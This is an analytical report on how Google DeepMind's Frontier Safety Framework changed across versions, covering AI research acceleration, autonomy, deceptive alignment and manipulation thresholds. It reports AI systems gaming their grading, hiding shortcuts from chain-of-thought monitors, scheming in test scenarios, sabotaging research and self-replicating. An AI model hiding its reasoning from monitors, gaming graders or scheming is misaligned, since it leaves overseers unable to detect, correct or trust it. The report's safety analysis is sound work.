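| 1.0 | Could significantly speed up research at a leading lab, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress | Could automate the whole research pipeline at a fraction of the cost of human labour |
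| 2.0 | Can make, or has made, AI progress substantially faster, for example twice the 2020 to 2024 rate | Can automate the whole pipeline at a competitive cost, compared with people who use AI tools |
| 3.0 and 3.1 | Has been used to make AI progress substantially faster than "historical rates" | Can automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost |

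Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) replaced a threshold of tripled algorithmic progress with one of doubled overall progress, so the smaller number isn't necessarily a lower bar. Algorithmic progress means getting better results from the same computing power, and AI also improves because developers use more computing power. If each source accounts for half of all progress, tripling algorithmic progress would double overall progress (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). On that assumption the two thresholds are equivalent, though the company hasn't said that it derived one from the other.

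Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) dropped the figure and changed the condition for reaching this CCL. Earlier versions asked whether a model "could" or "can" speed up research, but a model must now have already done so. A newly trained model hasn't yet sped up any research, so the company can't find that it has reached the CCL until people have used it for a while. Any earlier warning has to come from the alert threshold.

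The automation threshold has probably become easier to reach. A model no longer has to be much cheaper than people, and it may no longer have to do the whole pipeline, depending on what "any" means. If replacing one team is enough, a model that could replace the team with the most routine work would qualify. If the model must be able to replace every team, the threshold is close to the old one.

In 2024 the company feared that cheap, full automation could lead to "hyperbolic growth in AI capabilities". In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, whereas exponential growth has a constant doubling time. Doublings would speed up in this case because better AI would do the research that leads to still better AI. If the first doubling took 12 months and each later one took half as long as the last, the total would be 12 + 6 + 3 + … months, which never exceeds 24. Real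 growth would run into limits, such as the supply of chips, before it became infinite, but most of the change would still come near the end, when people had the least time to react.

### What a doubling means

If AI progressed at twice its 2020 to 2024 rate, a law that took three years to draft and pass would come into force after six years' worth of progress at the earlier rate.

Doubling the pace of progress more than doubles the yearly growth in ability, because progress compounds. If a measure of ability grows fourfold each year at the old pace, then at twice the pace it makes two years' progress in one and grows 16-fold. At three times the pace, it grows 64-fold. After two years, it has grown 16-fold at the old pace, 256-fold at twice the pace and 4,096-fold at three times the pace.

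The figures in versions 1.0 and 2.0 were only examples, so the company wasn't strictly bound by them. But they showed that it had in mind a speedup closer to twofold than tenfold. Without a figure, nobody outside the company can tell whether research that runs 1.3 times as fast has accelerated "substantially", or whether it would have to run three times as fast.

The baseline is also vaguer. If progress sped up by 30% every year, the change would never look dramatic next to the year before, but after three years the pace would be 2.2 times the original. Comparison with a fixed baseline of 2020 to 2024 would make this increase clear. "Historical rates" might mean the same period, or it might include recent years, in which case the threshold would rise as progress sped up.

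### From misuse to a cross-cutting risk

Versions 1.0 and 2.0 treated machine learning research as a misuse domain, although version 2.0 added that a model's research abilities might eventually worsen risks "in other risk domains". Version 3.0 removed the domain from the misuse section and gave three reasons for concern. A model with strong research abilities may be better able to undermine human control, its usefulness may tempt people to deploy it more widely, and outsiders may still misuse it to build other powerful models.

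Flynn and colleagues explained that misalignment was a risk here partly because companies would probably build such models into their own development and deployment of AI. The company's own use may therefore be the dangerous one, and since version 3.0 Google has required a safety case review before large-scale internal use as well as before external release. For the misuse CCLs, it reviews the safety case only before external release, because an outside attacker can't misuse a model that never leaves the company. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) merged the domain with misalignment and applies the internal-use requirement to "high-risk" uses, such as automating AI research. Further development of the model doesn't need this review.

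Version 3.1 names structural risks, alongside misalignment and misuse, as a way a model's research ability could lead to severe harm. Google DeepMind's researchers left structural risks out of their 2023 paper because testing a model reveals little about them. The company still hasn't found a way to test for them, so it measures a model's research ability and assumes that the structural risks grow with it. The safeguards it lists for the domain include monitoring, audits, alignment training and limits on what the model can access. These act on the model or its users, so they would do little about a structural risk such as a rivalry between two governments.

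### Four threat models

In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind named four main threat models for this domain:

- Proliferation and misuse: malicious people find it easier to develop dangerous AI, which existing rules may not be able to control.
- Systemic dependence on untrusted systems: researchers rely more and more on AI, and a very capable but misaligned assistant subtly subverts their work.
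- Geopolitical and economic destabilisation: some countries or companies automate AI research well before others, which upsets relations between states or concentrates economic power.
- Rapid progress that outpaces institutions: AI improves faster than overseers and governments can respond.

A model that did exactly what its lawful owner wanted could still cause destabilisation or leave institutions unable to keep up. This is the main difference from the CBRN and cyber domains, where somebody has to intend an attack.

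A safeguard against one of these threats can make another worse. Strong protection of a model's weights hinders proliferation, but it also keeps the ability to automate research in a few hands, which concentrates economic power. In the Framework, Google DeepMind weighs security against its harm to innovation but doesn't discuss how security can concentrate economic power.

The company traced the model's part in all four threats to two abilities, accelerating research and automating it. It expects them to appear together, but it set a CCL for each because either alone could raise some of the risks. If AI tools doubled the speed of research, governments would have half the time to respond, even if people still checked every step. If a model replaced a team without working any faster, governments would have as much time as before, but the company would depend on research that no person had done.

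Google DeepMind didn't try to calculate the harm from these threats, mainly because it had no historical data. That is a fair reason for not estimating how many people would suffer if regulation fell two years behind, but it doesn't explain why the company removed the figure from the acceleration threshold. That threshold describes the pace of research, not the harm, and the company had twice suggested a figure for that pace.

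### Why this domain gets the highest security levels

Google DeepMind recommends security level 3 for the acceleration CCL and level 4 for the automation CCL, compared with 2+ for the misuse CCLs. A thief who steals a model that is good at hacking gains one dangerous ability, and the company expects defenders to respond with AI of their own. The recommended levels are higher for the research CCLs because a thief with enough computing power could use a model that automates AI research to soon reach abilities "much more powerful than those in the other CCLs". Google DeepMind thinks this could be catastrophic if no effective defence exists, so it recommends level 4 for automation despite the "substantial innovation costs".

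Google DeepMind accepts a lower security level for acceleration because it expects the speed-up to come from models built into a company's tools and working methods, so a thief who took only the weights would get only part of the benefit. Google DeepMind first made this argument in version 3.0, but it had already recommended level 3 in version 2.0.

At level 3, a developer might ensure that no one person can access the weights alone. At level 4, it might also isolate the weights and better protect its data centres. These measures also have to stop a model from copying itself out. The company acknowledges that RAND didn't design the scale specifically for this domain.

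Google DeepMind adds that the frontier AI field "as a whole" must adopt level 4. In its February 2025 announcement, it called security a "collective-action problem", and a calculation shows why. Suppose five developers have equally capable models, and each has an independent 10% risk of theft each year. The chance that a thief gets at least one model that year is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If one developer cuts its own risk to 1%, the chance falls only to about 35%. If all five do so, it falls to about 5%.

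In version 2.0 of the Framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It dropped that warning from version 3.0, but it can still accept weaker security than it recommends if rivals protect similar models no better. Every developer could use the same reasoning to wait for the others.

The calculation also assumes that all five companies reach the threshold together. If one gets there first, it is the only target, and the risk of theft depends entirely on its own security. Level 4 would do the most good then, whether or not any other company had adopted it. Google DeepMind also warned in 2025 that this kind of security would take time to build, and faster research leaves less time between one threshold and the next.

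### The company's own research as evidence

When Google DeepMind tests a model for misuse, it has to allow for attackers who will work harder than its testers to bring out a dangerous ability. But it doesn't expect other groups to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. If its own researchers use a model every day and their work goes no faster, outsiders probably can't get much more out of it. In versions 3.0 and 3.1 of the framework, the company therefore allows itself to use its own research progress as part of judging whether a model has reached the machine learning CCLs.

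Using a record of real research is sensible because it comes closer to what the threshold describes than a benchmark can. But research may also speed up because a company has bought more chips or hired more people, and the company would have to separate those causes from the effect of AI. A record of past work is also less informative about a model that researchers have only just started to use. Finally, outsiders can't inspect a company's research the way they can run a public benchmark.

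### Results for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on the Research Engineering Benchmark (RE-Bench), a set of seven machine learning tasks that take a person several hours each. It left out two tasks that need internet access. The model made 24 two-hour attempts at each of the other five. The company then drew random samples of 16 attempts, or 32 hours of work per sample, and usually took the best score in each. It used the average for one task, the Scaling Law Experiment, because the model couldn't see its own scores and so couldn't have picked out its best attempt.

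Gemini 3 Pro scored roughly twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks and about the same on the rest. Its combined score was "substantially below the alert threshold", and the company concluded that the model had reached neither CCL.

As with the CBRN knowledge questions, a low score on RE-Bench is more informative than a high one. The tasks are a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to automate the whole job. A low score is weaker evidence that a model can't accelerate research, because an assistant that can't finish a research task may still save people a lot of time on parts of it. Google DeepMind set separate CCLs for automation and acceleration because either ability might appear alone. Yet it reasoned that Gemini 3 Pro couldn't yet speed up AI progress substantially, since the model was below the alert threshold for automation.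 The report has no evidence about the pace of the company's own research, which would have helped test this inference.

Outside testers who examined the threat from untrusted systems found Gemini 3 Pro better at sabotaging AI research than earlier Gemini models, but not consistently able to carry out complex sabotage with many steps. They thought it unlikely that the model could cause a catastrophe this way while the company used it internally.

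The October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon includes a broader assessment of machine learning risks, separate from the one against the CCLs. In it, Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also that AI was starting to automate some components of the research, with people still involved. If the first finding is right, Argon hasn't reached the acceleration CCL.

The two findings are compatible, because the parts of a job that AI can't do limit how fast the whole can go. A standard formula describes this:

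overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of research time that AI takes over, and s is how many times faster AI does that share. If AI did 30% of the work ten times as fast, research overall would go only 1.37 times as fast. At the same tenfold speed, AI would have to take over about 56% of the work to double the overall pace and about 74% to triple it. The formula assumes that the steps follow one another and that people don't change how they work. The overall pace can rise quickly once AI takes over the slower parts.

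### METR's measurements of November 2026

Two METR publications suggest that research elsewhere may already be moving faster. The first, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers the same month as the Argon report. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's main estimate is that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up.

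Anthropic may have crossed Google DeepMind's old threshold, since version 2.0 gave a doubling as its example, but the estimate doesn't settle it. METR's baseline is later than 2020 to 2024, so if progress was already faster by then, the pace has more than doubled since the older period. But the threshold counts only acceleration that comes from using AI. If the pace doubled and AI caused 60% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to 1.6 times its earlier level. The current threshold has no number to compare with either figure.

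The evidence is also hard to check. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself, less than a year away. One company's uncertain figures are weak support for that date, but they give good reason to ask Google DeepMind how it measured "no significant" acceleration.

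METR's second publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers public models. It updates METR's measurements of time horizons, the length of the tasks that models can complete, judged by how long people take to do them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original measurements showed this length doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer and finds that some abilities are still improving exponentially. At anything like that pace, Gemini 3 Pro's low score from November 2025 is weak evidence of what current models can do.

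Longer horizons don't mean that models can run a research programme. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, too. Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by checking its answers automatically, but such checking is much harder for a task like choosing a research direction. This fits Google DeepMind's finding that people are still involved in its research, and it suggests that the need for judgement may limit the pace of research as a whole.

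Even if Google DeepMind is right about Argon, its finding applies only to its own research. How long governments have to respond depends on the fastest developer, so if Anthropic's pace has doubled, governments already have less time.

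## From autonomy to misalignment

Google DeepMind's 2024 Framework had a risk domain for AI models that could support themselves, but only because people might misuse them. It put off addressing the danger of models turning against people. The current Framework has a threshold for models that might undermine human control, but none for models that can support themselves.

### The autonomy domain of 2024

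A model would reach the autonomy threshold if it could acquire resources by itself and use them "to run and sustain additional copies of itself on hardware it rents". Google DeepMind called the risks large and hard to predict. Such a model could adapt well enough to do harm in many ways, and it could pay for its own growth. It might be especially hard to stop if "well-equipped bad actors" misused or supported it.

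A simple calculation, which isn't the company's, shows why the ability to pay its own way makes a natural threshold. Suppose each copy spends everything it earns on hardware for the next month. Then

copies next month = copies this month × (earnings per copy / cost per copy)

If a copy costs $1,000 a month to run and earns $900, a group of 100 copies shrinks to about 28 in a year. If each copy earns $1,100, the group grows to about 314, and if each earns $2,000, it grows to more than 400,000. Real growth would slow as the copies competed for the same work and hosting companies closed suspicious accounts. Still, a fairly small improvement near the break-even point could turn a model that someone has to keep paying for into one that spreads by itself.

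Google DeepMind defined the autonomy domain as "potential misuse", although a model that pays for its own copies sounds like a rogue AI. This definition may have been easier to defend, because it only required the company to assume that malicious people exist. It didn't have to consider whether a model might pay for copies of itself without anyone asking.

Misaligned AI came first in the 2024 list of possible additions, described as "systems acting adversarially against humans". Google DeepMind said this risk might need new parts in the Framework, including new evaluations and safeguards. So it seems to have put off covering misalignment because its existing methods didn't fit, and it gave no sign of thinking the risk unimportant.

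### Why Google DeepMind removed the domain

Version 2.0 (February 2025) has no autonomy domain. In a footnote, Google DeepMind explained that it left the domain out because the framework's new misalignment section covered "most of the advanced risk" and the remaining misuse risk called for "no heightened deployment mitigations" and only security level 2.

The second reason rests on threat models that the company didn't publish. One likely argument is that a model needs its own weights to run copies of itself. A customer who uses Gemini through Google's interface doesn't have the weights, so monitoring customers more closely would do little to prevent this kind of misuse. The danger would come mainly from theft of the weights, which is a problem for security measures to address.

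But needing only level 2 can't explain why Google DeepMind dropped autonomy. In the same version, the company recommended level 2 for its CBRN threshold and both of its cyber thresholds, and it kept those domains. The difference must have been that autonomy needed no extra deployment safeguards. That is a practical reason for dropping a threshold, since reaching it would have changed little about how the company released a model. Still, if a model had reached the threshold, outsiders would have learned that it could support itself.

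Google DeepMind also didn't address the 2024 argument in the footnote. It didn't say that self-supporting models would be less dangerous or easier to stop than it had thought. In its own 2024 tests, agents had failed most self-proliferation tasks, and Phuong had called self-proliferation one of the less likely threats, but the company cited neither point when it removed the domain.

### Deceptive alignment in version 2.0

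The first reason for the removal depends on what the new section covered. Google DeepMind used "deceptive alignment" for the risk that AI systems "purposefully undermine human control". Researchers often use the term more narrowly, for a model that behaves well in training because it has hidden aims. The company's definition also covers a model that openly undermines human control.

Both of the new Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) concern instrumental reasoning, which means working out what actions would serve a goal. Most of this reasoning is harmless. A model that has to book a flight works out that it needs the traveller's dates. The company was concerned about the point at which such reasoning gives a model enough of two abilities:

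- Situational awareness is the ability to work out relevant details of its deployment setting and use them.
- Stealth is the ability to get round basic oversight.

A model would probably need both situational awareness, to know what oversight there was, and stealth, to keep people from noticing what it was doing.

A model reached level 1 if it had enough of both abilities that, without extra safeguards, the company couldn't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. The safeguard for level 1 was an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. A model reached level 2 if the company couldn't detect or rule out the danger even with this monitoring. The company had no safeguard for level 2 and listed one as future work.

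These definitions differ from those in the other domains because they depend on what the company can rule out. A model could reach level 1 because it was dangerous, or because the tests were too weak to show it was safe. This cautious choice puts the burden of proof on the company. Level 2 also depends on the quality of the monitor. If the company replaced its monitor with a worse one, a model might move from level 1 to level 2 without any change in its abilities.

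The company planned to justify its decisions with one of two safety cases. In the first, it would argue that the model was below level 1 and couldn't substantially undermine human control. In the second, it would argue that monitoring would catch the model if it tried. Both arguments had to hold even if the model was trying to undermine control. Once neither held, the model was at level 2.

Google DeepMind declined to give an opinion on how likely deceptive alignment was, but people can reasonably prepare for a danger without agreeing on its probability. Suppose monitoring costs $10 million a year and would halve the chance of an incident that does $100 billion of damage. The monitoring pays for itself if the yearly chance of the incident is above 1 in 5,000, so someone who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 and someone who puts it at 1 in 10 can both support it.

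This argument is too broad, because it would justify including almost any enormous harm that takes little effort to prepare for. The company's stated rule was to choose domains where severe harm "may be most likely", but it applied that rule only to misuse. Applying it to misalignment would have required the company to say how likely severe harm was, which it had declined to do. It might have kept autonomy as a domain if it had asked only whether preparing for it was worthwhile.

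### How much of the old risk the new thresholds cover

The old threshold and the new ones measure different abilities, so a model could reach either without the other.

| Imaginary model | Autonomy threshold, 1.0 | Instrumental reasoning level 1, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Can earn money and run copies of itself, but can't get round oversight | Reached | Not reached |
| Understands its setting and can get round oversight, but can't earn money | Not reached | Probably reached |
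| Can do all of these things | Reached | Probably reached |

The new thresholds cover misaligned models better than the old autonomy threshold did. A model working inside Google could do serious damage without earning money or copying itself, and the autonomy threshold would not have covered that case.

They don't cover the first model in the table. If a criminal group stole its weights and ran the model, it wouldn't need to hide anything from the group, because the group would want it to spread. A monitor at Google wouldn't help either, since the model would be running elsewhere. This is misuse, the only risk the autonomy domain officially covered.

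The claim that the misalignment section covered "most of the advanced risk" is therefore odd for a misuse domain. It makes more sense if the company had been thinking about rogue models from the start and had classified them as misuse because it had no other category for them.

Other parts of the Framework cover some of what such a model might do. If its copies made money by breaking into computers, the cyber domain might apply. But copies that paid for themselves through small frauds or honest work would fall outside every domain.

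OpenAI made a similar change. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, OpenAI moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication from its main list to a list of research categories because it considered the threats "insufficiently mature" for full tracking. The commentary argues that this assessment was clearly wrong, because autonomy was improving fast and a new benchmark suggested that models were nearly able to replicate themselves.

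The industry as a whole still treated autonomy as a risk category. In June 2025, four months after Google DeepMind removed its autonomy domain, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) listed "advanced autonomous behavior" among the areas where consensus was emerging, beside CBRN and cyber threats. The Forum called these threats novel and said that methods for assessing them were still developing. Its category may be wide enough to include Google DeepMind's work on misalignment, in which case the company was still part of the consensus. Even so, the two decisions show that developers can agree an area matters but disagree about whether it is ready for a threshold.

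### The "illustrative" thresholds of version 3.0

In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) called its work on deceptive alignment "an industry leading approach". That September, it wrote in version 3.0 of the framework that the misalignment section was "illustrative only".

Google DeepMind kept the definitions of both levels but changed almost everything around them. It left misalignment out of its list of domains "because of its exploratory nature", attached no criteria for accepting the risk, and recommended no security level. It also removed the plan for two safety cases from the section. In version 2.0 the company had called monitoring a model's reasoning "an effective mitigation", but now it called this "one possible mitigation". It had also told developers to use the monitor in high-stakes deployments, but now wrote that a monitor "may be applied" in high-stakes internal ones.

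When it announced the new version, Google DeepMind (2025) said it was "expanding our risk domains". This was true of harmful manipulation. The announcement also described misalignment more broadly than before, but the Framework's commitments on it were weaker.

Google DeepMind dropped the autonomy domain partly because the misalignment section covered most of the risk. Seven months later, it made that section non-binding without bringing autonomy back. From 22 September 2025 to 17 April 2026, the Framework had no binding threshold for self-supporting or deceptive models.

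The machine learning research domain filled part of the gap, since the company required safeguards against misalignment for models that reached the CCLs for research ability. Those safeguards would not have applied to a model that was stealthy but not very good at AI research.

Google DeepMind tested for misalignment anyway. Its November 2025 threat model for Gemini 3 Pro was that a misaligned model could cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions. To do this, the model would need basic situational awareness and the stealth of a highly capable person. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of 11 situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges, and Google DeepMind concluded that it had reached neither level.

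The scores support that conclusion, but the stealth test is very small. The results table scores only four stealth evaluations, though the company mentions five elsewhere in its report, and one more success would have raised the score from 25% to 50%. The company also didn't publish the score needed to reach level 1, so readers can't tell how close Gemini 3 Pro came. If basic situational awareness is enough for severe harm, the model is below the threshold because of its limited stealth, which is the ability with the fewest tests.

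### The merger of April 2026

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind combined misalignment and machine learning research into one domain. It turned the old level 1 into the Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level (TCL), one of a set of lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe, and removed level 2.

| | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of misalignment | Exploratory section | Illustrative section, outside the list of domains | Part of a domain |
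| Lower threshold | Level 1, a CCL | Level 1, an illustrative CCL | A TCL |
| Upper threshold for stealth | Level 2, a CCL | Level 2, an illustrative CCL | None |
| Response at the lower threshold | Automated monitoring in high-stakes deployments | Monitoring "may be applied" | Periodic risk assessments, with safeguards if needed |
| Safety case at the lower threshold | Planned | Absent | Not required |
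| Explicit criteria for accepting the risk | None | None | Yes |

This clearly improves on version 3.0 at the lower threshold. When a model reaches the TCL, the company now promises to regularly assess the risk that remains after safeguards. An internal body must find this risk acceptable before release or high-risk internal use. If internal use would be too risky without further safeguards, such as monitoring the model's reasoning, these "will be applied".

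An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, says that the company "now tracks some risks earlier". This fits CBRN, which gained a new tier below its CCL, but not misalignment. The misalignment TCL has almost the same wording as level 1 had in February 2025, so the company will notice a stealthy model no sooner than before.

Google DeepMind now considers that model less dangerous. In versions 2.0 and 3.0, level 1 was a CCL, which by definition marks a heightened risk of severe harm. In version 3.1, the same abilities are a TCL, which indicates a risk of lesser harm, even though the definition of level 1 still refers to a model "significantly undermining human control". Google DeepMind calls the TCL a baseline above which misalignment risks "may begin to arise", so perhaps it always meant level 1 as an early marker and has now labelled it correctly. Still, it is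 hard to see why a significant loss of human control over an advanced AI would usually cause less than severe harm.

Several other protections apply only to CCLs. The company sets alert thresholds before CCLs but not before TCLs. It aims to tell governments about a model that has reached a CCL and poses an unmitigated danger to the public, but it states no such aim for TCLs.

The company can now also accept the risk at the TCL if it judges that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make it dangerous. In version 2.0, safety cases had to assume the worst about the model's propensities. Evidence about propensities is useful because ignoring it would mean treating a well-behaved model and a hostile one alike. But propensities are harder to test than abilities, as Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023.

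The company's list of changes includes the merger but not the removal of level 2. The company may have removed level 2 because it never had a safeguard, which would have left a model at that level with no obvious way to pass the framework's formal risk decisions. Or it may expect severe misalignment to come with strong research ability, so that the CCLs for accelerating and automating AI research will cover it.

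That expectation is plausible. A model that does a company's AI research would have access to valuable code and could influence later models, so its misalignment would be especially dangerous. A model capable of this research is also likely to be good at other things, including stealth.

But research ability is an imperfect substitute. Google DeepMind's examples of high-risk internal use are automating AI research and "building internal security infrastructure". A model could excel at building security infrastructure without speeding up AI research. If it were also too stealthy for any monitor to catch, it would have reached level 2 under the older versions. Under version 3.1, it would reach only the TCL, and the company would judge whether the remaining risk of *significant* harm was acceptable.

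The merger therefore made the provision firmer for models that are just beginning to be a concern and weaker for the most dangerous ones. The weakening may not matter yet, since no published result suggests that any Gemini model has been close to level 2, but the company would need to write a new threshold before models improve that far.

### Whether a model's reasoning can be monitored

Level 2 marked the point where reading a model's reasoning would no longer be enough. Without it, the Framework has no threshold for that point, so it matters how reliably written reasoning shows what a model is doing.

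In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described an accident in one training run. A penalty meant to discourage a model from taking shortcuts also reached its written reasoning. The model discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, an apparent improvement, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The model had partly learned to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning.

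A monitor that looked only for mentions of shortcuts would have missed about one in nine at the lower figure and more than one in three at the higher one. The lower figure means the reasoning was an incomplete record even without the accident. Anyone who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have thought the model had improved.

Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy should help, but the accident happened at a company that already knew about the danger. Other developers could make the same mistake without noticing.

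The result is limited evidence about loss of control. A model may need no written reasoning to take a shortcut on a training task, which is much simpler than undermining a company's oversight. A long, complicated plan is harder to carry out without writing anything down, so monitoring a model's reasoning may work better against the most serious behaviour than against small cheats. Monitors can also look at what a model does, and in version 3.1 the company lists monitoring of inputs and outputs alongside monitoring of reasoning.

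Other reports from 2026 support the same conclusion as Google's accident. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research suggesting that monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. The February 2025 safeguard would have mattered most in this situation.

Model design may also change. OpenAI's Astra uses a technique called "recurrent depth", which lets it work partly outside the step-by-step thinking of most reasoning models, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch report. The more a model reasons in a form that people can't read, the less a monitor of its written reasoning can find. This doesn't show that Gemini works the same way, but competitors often adopt each other's techniques if they improve results.

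Google DeepMind seems to have become less sure of the safeguard as well. It softened its wording in version 3.0, and in the TCL section of version 3.1 it mentions monitoring of reasoning only as an example in brackets. The evidence since then supports the more cautious wording and strengthens the case for a threshold like level 2, which would have required the company to say when it could no longer rely on this monitoring.

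### Loss of control in Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind described the threat model for misalignment in one paragraph for Gemini 3 Pro. Its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon has a whole chapter on loss of control. The TCL assessment is about four pages long, twice the length of the CCL assessment. A broader assessment of loss-of-control risks takes about 11 pages, including three on its key assumptions, and a separate part on alignment covers cheating and overreach.

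The broader assessment resembles the one that version 3.1 requires once a model has reached the TCL. But the company can run this kind of assessment at any time, so the assessment doesn't prove that Argon reached the TCL.

Google's main reassuring result is that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, according to Dragan and Popa. In rare cases during training, it did try to game its grading. The test result is good evidence that Argon has no strong tendency to attack its own oversight. But the TCL depends on whether Argon is able to, and the result doesn't rule that out.

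Earlier Gemini models did worse on a related test. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that they misbehaved in around 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when an automated tester pushed them harder. Scheming-related reasoning was notably more common in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5.

Researchers design such scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, so it should be far rarer in ordinary use. But a company that relies on AI for its own work may run many tasks. Suppose a model does a million tasks a day and one in 10,000 resembles a test scenario. If it misbehaves in 2–3% of those, that would be two or three incidents a day. Most might be trivial, and safeguards might catch the rest.

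Whether such a model is "very unlikely" to have dangerous propensities depends on how the company interprets the phrase. It could mean that the model almost never misbehaves in a single task, or that it will probably never misbehave in months of heavy use. The Gemini models in these tests might meet the first standard but not the second, and version 3.1 doesn't specify which applies.

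## Harmful manipulation

In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a Critical Capability Level (CCL) for models that are very good at manipulating people, an ability on the 2023 list of dangerous capabilities. The domain covers misuse, in which people use a model to manipulate others, whereas a model that manipulates its own overseers is a misalignment problem.

### The wording of the threshold

The CCL is one long sentence, and a model has to meet every part of it. Google DeepMind didn't define the separate phrases in version 3.0, so the meanings in this table are interpretations.

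| Phrase | Probable meaning | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "systematically and substantially change" | The model has large effects, and has them reliably | How large the effects must be, and on how many people |
| "beliefs and behavior" | People act differently as well as think differently | Whether a small act, such as signing a petition, is enough |
| "in identified high stakes contexts" | The effects occur in important settings that the company has chosen | Which settings, since the Framework doesn't list them |
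| "over the course of interactions with the model" | The target talks to the model directly | Whether leaflets or posts that a model writes for someone else count |
| "reasonably resulting in" | Severe harm is a reasonable thing to expect | How strong the evidence must be |
| "additional expected harm at severe scale" | The model adds severe harm compared with a world without generative AI | How much harm is severe |

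The word "substantially" could exclude a serious danger that the phrase about expected harm would cover. Suppose a model talks to two million voters before an election and changes the votes of one in a hundred. Its effect on the average voter is tiny and might not count as substantial change, but 20,000 votes can decide a close election.

Google DeepMind marked the manipulation CCL "exploratory" because research on manipulation "from a severe risk perspective is nascent", and warned that the definition might change a great deal. Version 3.1 kept both the wording and the label. The label has less effect here than it had for misalignment, because a model that reached this CCL would still need safeguards and an approved safety case before external release.

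### The research on persuasion

Flynn and colleagues wrote that the new CCL "builds on and operationalizes" the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people. The main source is *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). Most of its 20 authors worked at Google DeepMind, and one of them was Toby Shevlane, who had led the 2023 paper on extreme risks.

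El-Sayed and colleagues use "persuasion" for any influence on beliefs or actions that a person could in theory resist. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to weaken people's control over their decisions. Someone can manipulate another person using only true statements, for example by playing on their guilt. Real conversations often mix rational persuasion and manipulation. A fitness coach might cite good research on exercise and also shame a client about their body.

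The paper gives three reasons why generative AI changes the risk. A model can adjust its approach to each reply. Over a long conversation it can move someone in steps too small to notice. And there are far too many conversations for people to review. The authors then describe six mechanisms that a model might use:

- trust and rapport, which it can build through politeness, flattery or a claim to share the user's interests
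- anthropomorphism, the impression that it is like a human, which a name or a show of emotion can strengthen
- personalisation, or fitting the message to someone's views, mood or personality
- deception and lack of transparency, such as pretending to be an expert
- manipulative strategies, including threats, fearmongering and pressure to conform
- changes to how it presents a choice, such as adding a poor option to make another look better

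Some persuasion techniques are more harmful in themselves than others. Personalisation does little harm alone, since people also tailor good arguments to their audience, but it can make manipulation more effective. For example, a model with information that someone is anxious can produce messages designed to frighten them.

These mechanisms came from a literature review and workshops with academics, and the paper includes only those that existing research clearly links to persuasion. Much of that research is about people, robots or older computer systems. The paper is a good guide to what testers should look for. But it doesn't measure how often chatbots succeed in manipulating people or estimate how much harm would follow, so it can't show that manipulation is among the most likely sources of severe harm.

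### Why the Framework counts only outcomes

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from persuasion. Process harm is the damage manipulation does to a person's ability to decide for themselves, whatever they end up doing. Outcome harm is the damage that results from being persuaded, such as lost money or an injury. By their definitions, manipulation always involves process harm and rational persuasion never does, but either can cause outcome harm. For example, sound arguments for a healthier diet could lead someone toward an eating disorder.

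The paper recommends concentrating on process harm rather than outcome harm. People agree more readily that manipulation is wrong than on which outcomes are bad. Outcomes also have many other causes, which makes them harder to address, and technology companies had already focused mostly on outcomes. The authors also expected manipulation to lead to bad choices, so that reducing it would prevent both kinds of harm.

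By contrast, the Framework covers only outcome harms. In its Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind attributed this to the Framework's "capability-focused nature" but didn't elaborate. This is probably because a model shows an ability when it changes someone's mind, whereas its use of a manipulative tactic may show only a tendency. Severity is another possible reason, since it is hard to say how many people would have to lose some independence of mind before the loss was as bad as a mass-casualty attack.

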